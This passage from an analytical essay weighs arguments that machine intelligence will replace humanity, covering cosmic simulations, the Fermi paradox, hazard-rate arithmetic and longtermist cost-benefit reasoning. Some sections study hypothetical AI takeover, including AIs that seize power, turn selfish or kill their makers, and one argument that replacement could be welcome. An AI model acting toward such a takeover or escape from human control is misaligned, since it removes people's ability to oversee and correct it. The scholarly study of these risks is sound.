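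Most of these numbers are little better than guesses. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, therefore had a computer draw each factor at random from a wide range, at least 100,000 times. For example, he let the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence vary from 1 in 1,000 to all of them. He calculated one *N* for biological civilizations and another for artificial ones. He assumed that between 1 and 100 percent of intelligent species learn to communicate across interstellar space. For AI that can do so, he lowered the minimum to 0.01 percent, because a species must also succeed in building it.

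He then tried three assumptions about survival. In the first, the median biological civilization lasts 1,000 years and the median artificial one lasts a million. In the second, biology does as well as AI. In the third, AI does much better still. The results for the Milky Way were:

| Median biological lifetime | Median artificial lifetime | Artificial dominates | Biological dominates | Neither exists |
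|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 million years | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| 1 million years | 1 million years | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| 1,000 years | 100 million years | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

For the whole observable universe, artificial intelligence dominated in more than 99 percent of runs under all three assumptions.

AI still dominates more often in the second row, even though it has the extra hurdle and no advantage in survival. This is because De Visscher counts the galaxy as artificial whenever the equation gives more than one artificial civilization, however many biological ones there are. In that row, the median is about 68 biological civilizations and about 0.7 artificial ones.

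De Visscher defends the rule by arguing that AIs would spread through space far faster than their makers. That may be true, but it means he assumes machines prevail wherever they exist. The simulation then calculates how often machines exist somewhere in the universe, and with about 100 billion galaxies, they almost always do.

The percentages also depend on how easily life begins. When De Visscher made the origin of life extremely unlikely, about 95 percent of simulated galaxies and 70 percent of simulated universes were empty. In the remaining universes, AI was still several times as common as biology. AI therefore remains more common under many different assumptions about planets and life. But the simulations cannot test the assumption that machines outcompete their makers, because every run includes it.

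### One example, counted twice

Humans are the only technological civilization we know of, and machines haven't replaced us. So the number of observed cases of replacement is zero.

Dick starts with forecasts about Earth, including Moravec's, and applies them to the rest of the universe. That is a reasonable way to guess what aliens might be like. But the postbiological universe is not independent evidence that machines will replace biological intelligence on Earth, because Dick inferred it from forecasts that they will.

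Astronomy shows that other civilizations could have had billions of years to change from biological to machine intelligence, so even a slow change could have finished by now. If astronomers found a machine civilization that had grown out of a biological one, that would be good evidence that replacement can happen. Finding a biological civilization that had kept advanced computers under control for a million years would be even more informative, because it would show that replacement can be avoided for a very long time.

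### Caleb Scharf's doubt about the end point

The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf questions whether intelligence has to end up in machines. In *Where do minds belong?*, Scharf (2016) grants that the idea would neatly explain why we have not noticed any aliens, since we might fail to recognise such advanced machines. In the passage reprinted in Afflictor's *Is Biological Intelligence Really A Universal Dead-End*, he also grants that the logic looks solid on the surface, but he asks whether living things have to become ever smarter and more robust, and suggests that a civilization might return to "a quieter but more efficient, organic existence". The subtitle of Scharf's essay goes further and proposes that intelligence could have been moving back and forth between biology and machines for aeons.

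Evolution provides some evidence for his view. A young sea squirt swims around with a simple brain, then attaches itself to a rock and absorbs most of that brain, because brains use a lot of energy and it no longer needs one. A civilization that had solved its main problems might likewise find that more intelligence wasn't worth the resources. This would contradict the Intelligence Principle, under which a society never has enough intelligence.

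The comparison with sea squirts is weak because they face predators and compete with each other, but not with more intelligent sea squirts. A society that gave up its machines would be safe only if no rival kept them. Biology may not always be more energy-efficient either, since engineers could build machines that work more like brains.

Civilizations would also have to return to biology fairly quickly to change Dick's conclusion. If they typically spent 1,000 years as biological beings and then a million years as machines before changing back, they would still be machines 99.9 percent of the time. Scharf seems undecided. In The Daily Beast's *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, he wondered whether biological intelligence was "a fleeting thing", though he admitted that this was "quite a leap".

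### What the silence rules out

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch where all the extraterrestrials were. A civilization able to travel between stars could cross the galaxy in a few million years, and the galaxy is over 10 billion years old, so the absence of visitors needs explaining. Machines make this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, harder to explain because they could make the trip more easily than we could.

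Dick suggests that postbiological civilizations exist but have little interest in sending signals to creatures like us. De Visscher agrees, and adds that efficient machines would avoid leaving detectable signs because those signs waste resources. Both explanations are possible, but an empty galaxy would look just as silent, so we can't use the silence to decide whether these civilizations exist. De Visscher cites a 2018 analysis by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, which put the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way at 30 percent or more.

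A gloomier explanation is that AI destroys civilizations within a few centuries, for example by turning a conflict into a nuclear war, as an article on Centauri Dreams describes. This would explain the silence only if the AI was destroyed too, because an AI that killed its makers and survived could spread through the galaxy just as well as one that lived peacefully with them.

Milan Ćirković thinks we expect visitors only because we imagine aliens as conquerors. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he compares advanced civilizations that keep colonising new stars ("empire-states") with those that stay near home and use what they have as efficiently as possible ("city-states"). He argues that animals spread into new territory because natural selection favoured those that left many descendants, and that postbiological beings would lose this motive. Spreading out also slows communication, which matters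 a great deal to a civilization that mainly wants to compute.

A city-state would not soon run out of energy either. Nuclear fusion turns less than 1 percent of a star's mass into usable energy, but the gravity of the dead star left behind could supply at least ten times as much. An efficient civilization would also be hard to see. Astronomers are more likely to notice one that wastes energy, just as city lights are visible from space because street lamps waste light by sending it upwards.

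Ćirković doesn't dispute that machines will replace biological minds, but he separates replacement from expansion. If machine civilizations don't expand, then the absence of visible galactic empires is very little evidence about whether machines usually take over. Rees and Livio make the same point when they imagine electronic beings living quiet, contemplative lives.

But both accounts assume that natural selection stops when biological life ends, and Lewontin's three conditions for it can hold for machines too. If one machine civilization in a thousand made copies of itself and sent them to other stars, its descendants would soon outnumber the 999 that stayed at home. The city-state theory therefore holds only if almost every civilization shows restraint, or if some authority in each prevents any part of it from leaving.

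Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, makes this objection in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (June 2026). He is responding to the astrophysicist Sergei Popov, who argued that rational AIs would see no point in a galactic empire. Ivliev agrees about empires but asks why an AI would refuse to make backups. A single planet or star can suffer a disaster, so a cautious civilization would send small probes to other stars, carrying its knowledge and perhaps genomes or embryos.

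The cost would be low. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what a large nuclear power station produces in half a day. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. If the probes built a few more from local materials at each stop, they could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, less than 0.1 percent of its age. Ivliev expresses the choice as

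*pV* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a disaster at home over a billion years, *V* is the value of what would be lost, and *c* is the cost of the backups. The left side should also include the chance that a backup works. A 10-kilogram probe might preserve a library for a million years without being able to rebuild the civilization that wrote it. Still, if the probes are cheap enough, even a small chance of success could justify sending them.

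He concludes that no old civilization near enough to reach us ever developed self-sustaining machine industry in space. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. Companies are working on early parts of the technology. In June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a computing satellite, which is still far from a factory that can repair and copy itself around another star. The satellite has a payload of about 120 kilowatts, enough to run roughly 170 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

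If Ivliev is right, Dick's postbiological civilizations must be rare in our part of the galaxy. Perhaps life or intelligence seldom begins, in which case we can't infer anything about our own prospects from their absence. Or perhaps many civilizations reach roughly our stage and then fail, which would be a bad sign for both humans and machines.

His conclusion is also stronger than the search results support. Astronomers used NASA's WISE infrared telescope to look for galaxies whose inhabitants had captured most of the starlight and given it off as heat, and found no obvious cases. That is evidence against civilizations that use the power of a whole galaxy, but a few dead probes on an asteroid would give off no detectable heat. Ivliev predicts that the probes would be small, quiet and often inactive, and acknowledges that searches for alien objects in the solar system are underdeveloped.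 Until someone has searched the Moon, the asteroids and the stable orbits near the planets much more thoroughly, our failure to find a probe is weak evidence that none ever came.

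## What the arguments share, and what long time does to small chances

Five of the six arguments rely on competition in some form. Sutton expects the most intelligent agents to gather resources, Hendrycks expects companies to copy whichever AI earns the most, and Dick argues that societies pursue knowledge because it gives them an advantage over their rivals. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize expect any country that refuses AI to fall far behind. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write that anyone who insists on keeping people involved will eventually lose out to those who don't. The sixth argument, Hinton's comparison of brains with digital computers, would hold even without competition.

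| Argument | Claim it supports | What drives the change | What would block it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton's four steps, as he gave them to Patel | Power, for machines or augmented humans | Research that no world authority can stop, and the advantages of intelligence | A lasting world agreement, or owners who keep control of their AIs | Humans' power over other species; human history is mixed |
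| Tomasik and Hendrycks on competition | Power; Hendrycks also fears disappearance | Competition and natural selection | People deciding which AIs spread, or a singleton run by people | Ecology, animal breeding, computer models |
| Hinton on brains and computers | Ability | Exact copying and fast sharing of what machines learn | A low ceiling on machine intelligence | Existing AI systems, including the proofs of 2026 |
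| Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment | Power | Cheaper substitutes for people in companies, states and culture | Ownership, votes and laws that keep people influential | Horses, oil states, the English aristocracy |
| Barnett and colleagues on technology | Ability, and that nobody can refuse the technology | Economic and military advantage | A ban that countries trust, or a good substitute | Simultaneous inventions and failed bans, though some bans have lasted decades |
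| Dick and Rees on old civilizations | Ability and power, for civilizations in general | The pursuit of knowledge over billions of years | Early extinction, or deliberate restraint | No observed case |

The evidence is strongest for the claim about ability, since machines already surpass people at some intellectual work. The evidence about power consists mostly of comparisons with horses, chimpanzees and aristocrats, because machines have never ruled people. None of the six arguments shows that people must disappear.

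### A lasting pressure and no permanent barrier

All six arguments have the same form. Something keeps pushing towards replacement, nothing blocks it permanently, and there is enough time. An iron tower rusts in the same way, because air and water keep corroding the metal and no coat of paint lasts forever. But a barrier can last much longer than any of its parts if people keep renewing it. The Eiffel Tower originally had a permit for only 20 years, yet it is still standing after 137 because people repaint it about every seven years.

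The pressure might not last either. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in the gradual disempowerment argument every feedback loop makes things worse for people, and society slides towards catastrophe without any real opposition. He expects conflict instead. His "social singularity" is an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before that AI exists. He borrows from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

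This is a good objection to a forecast for the next fifty years. It is weaker over a thousand years, because if the option stays available, some forty generations will have the chance to take it. Opponents would have to win the argument again in every generation, or change society so much that their descendants no longer wanted the option.

People might also get better at acting together. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit accuses Mechanize's founders of ignoring this possibility. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate action and thinks that a civilization able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. He therefore rejects the determinism behind their argument for replacement, although he is a leading author of another such argument.

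### How a small yearly chance adds up

If the hazard rate *h* stays constant, the chance that an event happens within *T* years is

1 − e^(−*hT*).

An event with a 0.1 percent chance each year has about a 10 percent chance of happening within a century, 63 percent within 1,000 years and over 99.99 percent within 10,000.

In his 1980s essay *Nuclear War*, Hellman used this reasoning to argue against relying on nuclear deterrence, which he compared to playing Russian roulette once a day. With one bullet in a 600-chambered revolver, the player has about a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month and lasts 600 days on average. Adding chambers only postpones the death. Rendall (2022) puts the general rule more strongly in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, saying that any event with some chance of happening in a finite period is "all but inevitable, given long enough".

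The formula can also convert Tomasik's estimate of a roughly 75 percent chance of human-level AI within about 300 years into a yearly rate. The chance of not having it by then is 25 percent, so e^(−300*h*) = 0.25, and *h* is about 0.46 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of human-level AI within 1,000 years is 99 percent.

But Tomasik's 99 percent is his estimate of the chance that people will *build* human-level AI, barring major disasters, not the chance that it will replace them. If human-level AI had an even chance of leading to replacement, the chance of replacement would be about 50 percent. AI has also advanced so much since then that 300 years now looks far too cautious.

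Extending Tomasik's figure to 1,000 years also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same throughout. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a paper from October 2026, starts from a 75 percent chance of a different event, a permanent loss of human control over AI. This gives the same total hazard as Tomasik's figure, the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. But the paper counts only the danger during the takeoff, when AI is rapidly becoming more capable, so it would make no sense to convert that hazard into a yearly rate and apply it to the next thousand years.

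This paper and *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) both separate the risk of spending time at a given level of technology from the risk of moving to a higher one. If people stopped improving AI, they would avoid the risk of further steps, but the risk from existing systems would keep adding up. Either risk could lead to replacement. Another century with the same AI would give people more time to hand over their jobs to it, while a more capable model might take control soon after its release.

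The yearly hazard might also be zero. Suppose Tomasik had thought there was a 20 percent chance that human-level AI was impossible. For the total chance to reach 75 percent in 300 years, the yearly hazard would have to be about 0.92 percent if it was possible. The total chance would never exceed 80 percent, however long people waited. Few would now give impossibility such a high probability, but the chance of replacement has a similar ceiling if there is some chance that people can keep control forever.

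A long period without replacement would suggest that the yearly chance of it is low. Downey's *Hazard and Survival* gives the example of a tumour that has a 1 percent chance of progressing each year in half of patients and 3 percent in the other half. Each year without progression makes it more likely that a patient is in the lower-risk half, and after 20 such years the probability has risen from 50 to about 60 percent. Similarly, if people were still in charge after a thousand years with advanced AI, that would be a reason to think they were good at staying in charge, not that replacement was overdue.

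### When the yearly chance falls

People have made the same kind of prediction about nuclear war. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, recalls that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrongly called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". Nye objects that such arguments treat each year as an independent coin toss. He thinks that with human decisions, one result can change the odds of the next. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963, for instance, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened the leaders.

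Rendall doubts that human control makes much difference. He points out that murder is a human choice too, but if a city has ten murders a year, we can be confident that someone will be murdered there in the next decade unless something changes drastically. He is right that human choices can produce a steady risk, but a murder rate is steady because it combines the decisions of many people who mostly don't know each other. A few governments and companies control the most powerful AI, and they watch one another closely, so a near-disaster could change all their decisions at once, either by making them more careful or by starting a race.

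The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against a yearly chance as high as 10 percent, but it is consistent with 1 percent, which is closer to Rendall's own guess. The world would have had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting through 81 years at 10 percent, compared with a 44 percent chance at 1 percent.

If the yearly chance of an event keeps falling, the event may never happen. Nye quotes a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin, who supposed that the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and that people cut it by a fifth each year. The yearly chances are 1 percent, 0.8 percent, 0.64 percent and so on. They add up to only 5 percent for all time, even though the chance never reaches zero.

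An event is certain to happen eventually only if its cumulative hazard, the total of the yearly hazards, grows without limit, as the statistician Germán Rodríguez explains. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, expresses that total as "years at risk," the number of years at the starting rate that would be as dangerous as the whole future. If the hazard of replacement starts at 0.1 percent a year and falls smoothly by half every century, the whole future is as dangerous as about 145 years at the starting rate, and the chance that replacement ever happens is only about 13 percent. If the hazard instead stays level for each century and then drops by half, the chance is 18 percent.

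The speed of the fall matters a great deal, as these four cases show:

| Yearly hazard of replacement | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 63% | Over 99.99% | Certain |
| Starts at 0.1%, falls to half after 1,000 years and a tenth after 9,000 | 50% | 91% | Certain |
| Starts at 0.1%, halves smoothly every century | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Even odds of 0.1% forever or zero forever | 32% | 50% | 50% |

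The slowly falling hazard is 0.1% × 1,000/(1,000 + *t*) after *t* years. It approaches zero, but so slowly that its sum over the years grows without limit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why a hazard might fall fast enough. Writing about existential catastrophe, they argue that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In their model, the hazard can rise as dangerous technologies arrive and then fall as people spend more on protection. The argument may not work as well for replacement, because rich people might spend more on keeping control of AI, but they might equally well spend the money on having AI run their affairs.

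Halting technological progress wouldn't make people safe either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster. A ban on superintelligence would have a similar problem unless people used the time to keep reducing the ban's yearly chance of failure.

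*Survivorship curves and existential risk* shows that reducing a hazard early improves the odds of survival more than making the same reduction later. Suppose an event has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. If people halve that chance after 100 years, they have a 58 percent chance of avoiding the event for the first 1,000 years. If they wait 500 years to halve it, they have a 47 percent chance.

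Eubanks describes two ways to keep reducing a risk, which he calls being many and being smart. Suppose hard drives have a 50 percent chance of failing each year. Someone who starts with one drive, adds another every year and replaces any that fail has a 29 percent chance of keeping the data forever, if the drives fail independently. This works because one surviving copy is enough to preserve the data. Preventing superintelligence is the opposite kind of problem. One failure may defeat the whole effort, so each additional country able to build it adds to the danger.

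That leaves being smart, which means getting ever better at predicting and avoiding dangers. A civilization would probably find this easiest with machines' help, but letting them do more of the thinking would bring replacement closer.

### Which event comes first

Extinction or a permanent ban could also prevent replacement by happening first. Suppose the chance of replacement is a constant 0.1 percent a year, and the chance of extinction or a ban is a constant 0.02 percent a year. Replacement then comes first in 0.1/(0.1 + 0.02), or about 83 percent, of cases. In the other 17 percent it never happens, though without those other risks it would eventually have been certain. Rendall likewise accepts that something else may destroy us before a nuclear war breaks out.

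Because the natural risk of extinction is so low, nearly all of the 0.02 percent would have to come from dangers people create, such as war and engineered disease, or from a permanent ban, since a ban that eventually broke down would only delay replacement.

If the yearly risk of replacement stayed constant, avoiding replacement for long would be very hard. To have an even chance of avoiding it for 10,000 years, people would need to keep the risk below 0.007 percent a year, or about 1 in 14,000. For a 90 percent chance, they would need to keep it to about 0.001 percent a year.

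No human institution has a long enough record to show that it is this reliable. To be 95 percent confident that a ban had a yearly chance of failure below 0.007 percent, we would have to watch it work without failing for about 43,000 years. But nobody has measured the chance of replacement either, so the 0.1 percent used here is only an illustration. The true figure could be many times higher or lower.

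### Why six arguments count for less than six

The six arguments could each be fairly convincing and still be inconclusive together if they share an assumption. If each had a 70 percent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all six were wrong would be 0.3⁶, or about 0.07 percent. But suppose they all assume that technological progress will continue, and that this assumption has a 20 percent chance of being false. The chance that all six fail is then at least 20 percent, almost 300 times as high.

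The arguments also have a common history. Fisher and Severini trace the basic pattern to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1993 Vinge named three mechanisms that would take technology beyond humanity: ever-faster progress, an intelligence explosion, and people's desire for an advantage over their competitors. He thought these made the outcome inevitable, while Bostrom later called it only likely. Hendrycks and Mechanize's founders rely on a form of competition that closely resembles Vinge's third mechanism. Dick built on Moravec's forecasts.

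A common history doesn't make the arguments wrong. If the competitive pressure is real, different people could notice it independently, just as Bell and Gray both saw how to build a telephone. But we can't count every repetition of the point as new evidence.

Some of the arguments also depend on one another. Hinton's is about ability, so it supports replacement only when combined with an argument that ability leads to power. Tomasik's argument that competition leads to power holds only if machines can outperform people. If either step fails, the combined case fails. The gradual disempowerment argument adds more independent support than most, because the process it describes could still happen if AI stopped improving at roughly the human level.

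### What a certain replacement would leave open

Even if replacement were certain to happen eventually, its date could be very uncertain. If the chance of replacement were 0.1 percent each year until it happened, there would be a 5 percent chance of it happening within 51 years and a 5 percent chance of it taking more than about 3,000 years.

It would also be unclear how power would change hands. Machines might seize it in a war, voters might grant it, or people might give up one decision after another without noticing how much they had lost. People who agreed to a handover could at least try to attach conditions, such as a guaranteed share of land and energy.

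Much would depend on the machines' values. Hendrycks illustrates this with a fictional laboratory called OpenMind, which thinks hard about safety and then discovers a simple method for building human-level AI. It sells the method so cheaply that rivals have little reason to develop their own, and nearly all advanced AI ends up reflecting the intentions of OpenMind's trustworthy researchers. In this story too, machines could do most of the world's thinking, and for people's benefit.

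Hendrycks considers the story highly improbable. He thinks we can predict that AIs will tend to be selfish without knowing how they will work, as people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity. But those predictions relied on records of many earlier eclipses, and we have no record of machines replacing biological intelligence. Tomasik, whose main concern is suffering, expects that an AI that seized control of Earth would colonise the galaxy and might not care about the suffering of weaker creatures, but he leaves open whether this would lead to more suffering than the alternatives.

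People's living conditions could vary just as widely. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen even in a booming economy, for instance if companies stopped maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose. But people who had lost only their influence would still have homes and food, and might have time to try to regain some of that influence.

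## The case for looking far ahead: longtermism applied to AI

There are practical reasons to plan now for the possibility that machines will replace people, even if nobody can say when or how that might happen. These reasons hold even for someone who cares only about people alive today and their children. There is also an ethical argument that the far future matters more than anything else we can affect. That argument has much larger implications but is much easier to dispute.

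### Practical reasons for a long view

The statistician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War, wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* correctly lists this as a failed prediction. But his reasons for expecting such a machine didn't depend on its arriving by 2000, and anyone who dismissed them in 2001 would have been badly prepared for 2026.

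People who ask whether machines will take over separately from when can correct one answer and keep the other. They should still say what would count against their long-run claim, such as several generations of cheap, very capable AI with people firmly in charge, to avoid Drago's objection that nothing could refute it.

A long view also helps people distinguish measures that solve a problem from those that only delay it. Suppose a country requires a human to approve every bank loan. The rule might work well for ten years, but over a hundred years, banks would always have a reason to make the approval a formality, and every new government could repeal it. A useful test is whether a measure would still work if AI became a thousand times cheaper. A fixed limit on the number of chips anyone may own would fail this test as algorithms improved. Delays can still be worthwhile if someone uses the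 extra time to work on a solution.

Good also complained that "the urgent drives out the important". A finance minister with a budget due this week won't spend time thinking about who should own the machines in 2100. Yet some arrangements are easier to make early. Norway passed the law creating its oil fund in 1990 and paid in the first money in 1996, so politicians agreed on the rules before there was any money to fight over. A law giving every citizen a share of the income from AI would similarly be easier to pass before a few owners became rich enough to block it.

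Early preparation can also be wasted. Someone trying to make AI safe in 1965 would probably have planned for programs that followed hand-written rules, not for neural networks whose makers don't fully understand them. People who prepare decades ahead should therefore focus on questions that depend little on the technology, such as whether a machine may own property.

### Why slow progress would still leave our time unusual

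Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that this century could produce the technology for rapid expansion through the galaxy, and so determine the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years. He admits that this sounds "wild" and that people should be suspicious of anyone who claims to live at such a special time.

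But he thinks the alternatives are just as strange. If expansion takes 100,000 years to begin, that is only about 0.001 percent of the galaxy's age, so we would still be among its earliest inhabitants. Someone who thinks expansion will never happen has to make a confident claim about everything our descendants, or their machines, will ever do. Humanity could plausibly die out first, since most species do, but it would be strange to be nearly certain of it.

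This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow progress would make the subject unimportant, but it doesn't show that people alive today can do much, because living early doesn't necessarily make them influential. If expansion is 100,000 years away, a thousand centuries will pass before it begins, and the argument gives no reason to think ours matters more than any other.

### Greaves and MacAskill's calculation

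Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in what we do now. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the stronger view that our impact on the far future, meaning everything more than about 100 years away, is the most important feature of our actions today. They apply this claim to a few major choices, such as how a society spends its money or which career a person takes up. They argue that in those choices, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does far more good there than in the next 100 years.

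Greaves and MacAskill's argument holds only if the future contains an enormous number of lives, a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and people today can change the far future in a lasting way. They therefore look for conditions that tend to continue once they begin. Extinction is the clearest case. Rule by a superintelligence could also become locked in, because a machine could copy itself indefinitely and would never grow old.

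They take their estimates of future lives from six scenarios:

| Where civilization lives | How long it lasts | Lives, if all are biological | Lives, if digital minds are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million years | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10 billion years (1 billion with digital minds) | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10^36 | 10^45 |

The argument depends on the expected number of future lives, an average that weights each possibility by its probability. The largest possibilities dominate this average. A 50 percent chance that there will be no future people only halves it, while a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. Because that figure depends on speculative scenarios, they also consider 10^18 and 10^14. The lowest figure assumes that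 people never leave Earth and that digital minds never exist.

They then compare ways of spending $100. Nets that protect people from malarial mosquitoes save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 percent chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. The billion then lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. Multiplying by the number of future lives gives the last row but one of this table:

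| $100 spent on | If 10^24 lives are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 lives | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Mosquito nets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Even the lowest figure for AI is 4,000 times the figure for mosquito nets. But the evidence for the AI figure is much weaker than the evidence about asteroids, which astronomers can count. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard data on how much good AI safety work does. Their 0.1 percent estimate of the risk is cautious, since the median AI researcher in a survey they cite put it at 5 percent. Their claim about what $1 billion can achieve is harder to check. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30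 million a year on it, and they expect additional money to do less good as total spending grows.

### If most future minds are machines

Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones, so replacement need not reduce the number of future lives they count. In their largest scenario, the Milky Way holds a billion times as many lives if digital minds are possible as it does if they are not. Replacement might create most of the value the future could contain if those minds can have good lives, but a galaxy populated only by machines that feel nothing would contain no welfare.

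The figure of a trillion lives for $100 also depends on the answer, because it treats an AI catastrophe as at least as bad as extinction. A machine takeover might not leave the future empty. Suppose 10^24 minds will exist either way, and that their lives will have an average quality of 1 if people manage the arrival of superintelligence well, and *m* if machines seize power. The benefit of spending $100 to prevent a takeover is then

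10^−12 × 10^24 × (1 − *m*).

If the machines feel nothing, *m* is 0 and preventing the takeover has a benefit of a trillion lives. If their lives are 90 percent as good as the lives they replace, *m* is 0.9 and the benefit falls to 100 billion. If they suffer as much as the others would have flourished, *m* is −1 and the benefit rises to two trillion. If their lives are better than the ones they replace, *m* is above 1 and preventing the takeover makes the future worse.

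That last case is close to Derek Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves with artificial creatures. The deaths of all eight billion people alive today would hardly affect the calculation, since those people would make up less than one in 100 trillion of the lives it counts. Many people will see this as a reason to distrust the calculation rather than to welcome a takeover. Calculations that count only people alive today can give very different answers.

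Nobody can reliably tell whether a machine feels anything, although Greaves and MacAskill say that leading theories of mind allow for it. One response is to multiply the number of possible digital lives by the probability that digital minds can have experiences. If that probability is 10 percent, 10^45 lives become 10^44, which is still far more than would be possible with biological life alone. But Christian Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) that this uncertainty may be closer to uncertainty about morality than to ordinary uncertainty about facts, in which case multiplying may not be right.

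The prospect of machine minds somewhat strengthens Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism. People who hold a person-affecting view may deny that extinction is bad in itself, because people who never exist can't miss anything. But if a huge population will exist either way, the issue is how well it lives, and on most theories better lives are preferable. The exceptions are narrow person-affecting views, on which nobody can compare two futures that contain different individuals.

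### Counting later lives for less

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later benefits and harms count for less. At a rate *d*, a benefit in *t* years counts 1/(1 + *d*)^*t* as much as the same benefit today. At 3 percent, a benefit counts about 5 percent as much if it comes in a century, and roughly one seven-trillionth as much if it comes in a millennium.

Such a rate would defeat the ethical argument, as Greaves and MacAskill accept. Their lowest estimate is ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. At 3 percent a year, all the lives more than 100 years away would count for about as much as 170 million lives today. Spending $100 on AI risk would then save the equivalent of 0.0002 of a life in the far future, less than a hundredth of what the same amount spent on mosquito nets would achieve.

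Whether to discount the future depends on the reason. It makes sense to value £1,000 now above £1,000 in two centuries because money can grow if invested. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 to Boston in 1790, and by 1990 the fund had grown to almost $5 million. This reason doesn't apply to lives, which can't earn interest. It is also reasonable to discount a benefit that may never arrive, but the discount should match the actual uncertainty. Pure time preference, by contrast, counts a harm for less merely because it happens later.

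With a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, someone in the 1250s would have considered one death in their own time about as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today. That is very hard to defend, since pain hurts just as much in a later century. Greaves and MacAskill say that moral philosophers almost universally reject pure time preference, while economists are more divided. In a survey of economists who specialise in the subject, 38 percent agreed that the rate should be zero.

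The best defence of discounting future lives is that people may care more about those close to them, such as their own children, and perhaps about their own generation too. This might justify giving contemporaries some priority, but not a discount rate that makes everyone in the year 3000 almost worthless. Similarly, a mother who rescues her own child first doesn't think a stranger's child counts for only one seven-trillionth as much.

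### How our influence fades

Tarsney accepts that future lives count equally and asks whether anyone can predictably improve them. Studies he cites found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declines towards chance about five years ahead, and he knows of no collection of forecasts that extends more than a century ahead. He therefore built a model in which the effects of our actions wear off.

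In Tarsney's example, a donor has $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would give people about 10,000 additional years of healthy life. The donor could instead try to raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for that whole time, could raise this chance by one percentage point. The $1 million pays for 20,000 of the 10^16 hours that people will work in that period, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14.

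Later events can cancel the benefit. A catastrophe might destroy civilization anyway. Or, if humans had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken their place. If such events happen at a rate of *r* a year, the chance that the donor's help still makes a difference after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), which works just like a discount rate. Tarsney supposes that people on Earth continue to enjoy six billion years of healthy life each year. If they never leave the Solar System, the donor's expected contribution is about

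2 × 10^−14 × 6 × 10^9 / *r* = 0.00012/*r*

years of healthy life. This exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or about 1 in 83 million a year. Hardly anything about human history suggests that much stability. If people instead spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the space they occupy grows with the cube of time. The long-term option then wins if *r* is below 0.000135, or about 1 in 7,400 a year.

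Tarsney chose most of these numbers to be unfavourable to longtermism. If $1 million could reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and the future Solar System supported a hundred times as much well-being as Earth does now, the first limit would rise to 0.6 percent a year, which a civilization might well stay within.

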